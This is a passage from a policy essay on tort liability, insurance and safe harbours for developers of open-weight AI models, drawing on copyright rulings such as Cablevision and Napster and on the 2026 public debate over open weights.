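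The developer recoups the cost of the filter only if victims recover damages for at least one-sixth of the harm it would have prevented. If criminals run the model privately and victims recover 5 per cent, the filter costs the developer $5 million and saves it $1.5 million. Judge Posner's rule in *Aimster* would help victims by making the developer prove that a precaution was too expensive, but victims would still have to show which model the criminal used.

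Developers can also be too careful. Suppose the filter made the model useless for virology research worth $40 million. A court should not require the filter, but a developer that feared losing $12 million in court might install it anyway.

### What copyright rulings did to investment

The best evidence on how such rules affect companies comes from two copyright disputes. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on Cablevision's servers instead of in their homes. Television companies sued, and a judge ruled for them without a trial in March 2007, but an appeals court in New York ruled for Cablevision in August 2008. Until then, investors feared that copyright owners would sue young cloud companies over files customers stored.

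In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) used data on 243 cloud companies to compare venture capital investment in the United States and the European Union before and after the Cablevision ruling. They measured cloud investment as a share of all venture investment in information technology, so that a general boom or slump would not distort the results. From 2006 to 2010, this share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. They estimated that the Cablevision ruling, together with French and German rulings against similar services, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years.

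The increase was clear among companies that store customers' files, but not among companies that sell ready-made software and had less to fear from copyright claims. This suggests that the ruling mattered.

The size of the effect is less certain. European cloud companies had been receiving only about $7 million a quarter, so a few deals could have changed the comparison. The results for France and Germany are weaker still. Lerner and Rafert recorded no venture investment in either country's cloud companies in the years just before the rulings there, so the "decline" they report means investment grew less than in the rest of the EU.

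CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned Lerner's original study and helped fund the 2015 paper. The dispute Cablevision won was also about its own copying, whereas concerns about open-weight models are mostly about what users do. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they could not tell whether the public was better off overall, because they did not measure the effect on new films and other creative work.

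Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 founders, executives and investors from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms about the years after the *Napster* ruling went against the company. They said venture funding for digital music "became a wasteland", according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*. One company could block nearly all the files the labels asked it to, but the labels demanded that it carry none of their music. Some founders said the labels had threatened to sue them personally.

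Carrier (2013) published the quotations in *Copyright and Innovation* without names. He reports that 28 interviewees approved their quotations or suggested minor changes, and that the law review checked the other three people's words against recordings. These checks show that he quoted them accurately, but some interviewees had lost companies and had reason to blame the labels.

In *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, the record industry's lawyer, Marks, replied that media and entertainment companies' share of venture investment grew from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent after *Grokster*. Carrier answered that this category also includes televisions and sports facilities, so its growth reveals little about digital music. He was right, but his own interviews cannot show how much of the fall in music funding the courts caused. A judge first ordered Napster to stop in 2000, as the internet boom was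 ending, and Lerner and Rafert note that venture investment fell by almost 90 per cent over the next two years.

Carrier's interviews are better evidence of how companies use vague rules. A record label official told Carrier that where the law was unclear, he would defend the most aggressive interpretation of his rights. Carrier therefore objects to rules that depend on whether a company acted "reasonably", because the labels could use them to prolong lawsuits. The safer-design test has the same weakness. Amazon could afford three years of litigation before winning a case, but a start-up might run out of money first.

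Carrier's findings probably overstate how much an ordinary negligence rule would frighten AI developers. Copyright owners could claim up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, even if they had lost nothing, whereas a fraud victim would normally recover only the amount lost.

### The limits of deterrence

A developer cannot change weights it has already published, so the threat of liability has most of its effect before release. A judgment might make the developer more careful with later models, but the developer could release several of those before the case ends.

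Many developers are also beyond the practical reach of American courts. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Chinese companies currently dominate open-weight AI, and a victim who wins damages against one may be unable to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. Suppose the developer in the example withdrew its model and 80 per cent of the misuse moved to a Chinese one. The harm would fall only from $50 million to $40 million, and lawful users would lose the American model. The harm could even increase if the Chinese model had weaker safeguards. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests that found Chinese models much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Misuse is less likely to move abroad when the American model has a dangerous ability that no foreign rival has yet matched.

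Legislators could instead focus on the people who modify models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that they may find it easier to foresee the risks they introduce. But a hobbyist with $20,000 in savings can lose no more than that in a civil case, even if the variant causes $5 million of harm. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof". The threat of prison can deter someone with no money, as the UK's new offences are meant to do, but the police have to find the person first.

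Even the richest company is judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too big for anyone to compensate. For example, if a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million. But a developer worth $10 billion expects to pay only $10,000, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

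Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe in smaller cases, when they can still afford to. If the same release had a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that revealed the danger, a court would have to add about $1 billion to the damages for that accident. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the larger risk in advance. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

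Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurers could then require testing before release or charge more for a model that did badly on the tests. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A company that can't be held liable has little reason to buy it.

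Published weights would be awkward to insure. An insurer can require a hosting company to fix a fault before renewing its policy, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Claims could also keep arriving for as long as people use those copies. An insurer might therefore cover only the first few years or charge more than a small developer could pay.

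### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Public debate in the summer of 2026 was mainly about whether to restrict open-weight models, and less about who should pay for harm. It followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

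Technology companies defended open-weight models in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models, and that competition keeps prices down. Google and OpenAI also signed it, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

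The companies also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting until harm is demonstrated could work for fraud, but would be too late for a biological weapon.

Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined to sign. In a statement on the company's website, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

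Critics suspect commercial motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules made in the name of safety protect the largest companies from competition (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if testing delayed its open-weight rivals. That is a good reason to keep the tests independent of the companies, but it does not refute the argument about viruses.

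Safety and consumer groups made broader demands. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They did not ask for a ban on open weights or for new rights to sue.

Scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law, the law of civil claims for harm, should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI. Weil thinks it should play the central role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical and argues that lawsuits would leave the first real safety standards to judges and juries who lack technical expertise. That is a serious objection to a vague duty of care, but legislators could avoid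 much of the problem by specifying the precautions themselves.

### Protection in return for testing

A conditional safe harbour would protect a developer from most lawsuits over other people's misuse if the developer had taken specified precautions before release.

For an open-weight model, the conditions for protection would have to include an independent test of what the model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm, similar to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The model would have to score below a set level of danger. Otherwise, a developer could discover a serious risk, publish the weights anyway and still claim protection. A developer that hid its results or encouraged misuse would lose the protection.

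The value of a safe harbour depends on the rule that applies without it. Suppose testing costs $2 million and the developer in the example also has to install the $5 million filter. Under strict liability, the safe harbour would reduce the total cost of publishing from $13 million to $7 million, so a developer that expected to gain $10 million would publish after all. Under the safer-design test, a developer with the filter should already win in court, so the $2 million would mainly buy certainty. Under the capability test, the developer already owes nothing, so it would have no reason to join.

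*Cox* created the same problem in copyright law by leaving internet providers with little need for their safe harbour. Congress would therefore have to make developers liable for some misuse before a safe harbour could encourage testing.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal avoids this difficulty because it rewards open releases with protection from antitrust law, which AI companies want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. This protection could attract a company that does not fear being sued over misuse, but it offers little to a university or small developer that does not need it.

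Clear conditions would also partly answer Carrier's objection to vague rules, since a start-up could check before release whether it qualified. But the conditions would need regular revision. A list written in July 2025 would not have included the filtering method that O'Brien and colleagues published that August. It would be fairest to apply each revision only to models released after it.

The main cost of a safe harbour would fall on victims. In the example, $20 million of harm remains after filtering, and victims could not recover any of it from the developer. Congress could charge protected developers a fee and use the money to compensate victims, but the fee would have to be low enough that developers still wanted to join.

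Foreign developers could also qualify. If American cloud companies were liable for hosting untested models, they would have reason to ask Chinese developers for test results. That would not affect anyone who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

A safe harbour would still leave a developer free to publish an untested model and accept the risk of being sued. That may be tolerable if the likely harm is fraud, but not if the model could help someone start a pandemic, because the developer could neither pay for the damage nor recall the weights. Mandatory testing is the better rule for models that might be that capable, provided the government can stop the release of a model that fails.
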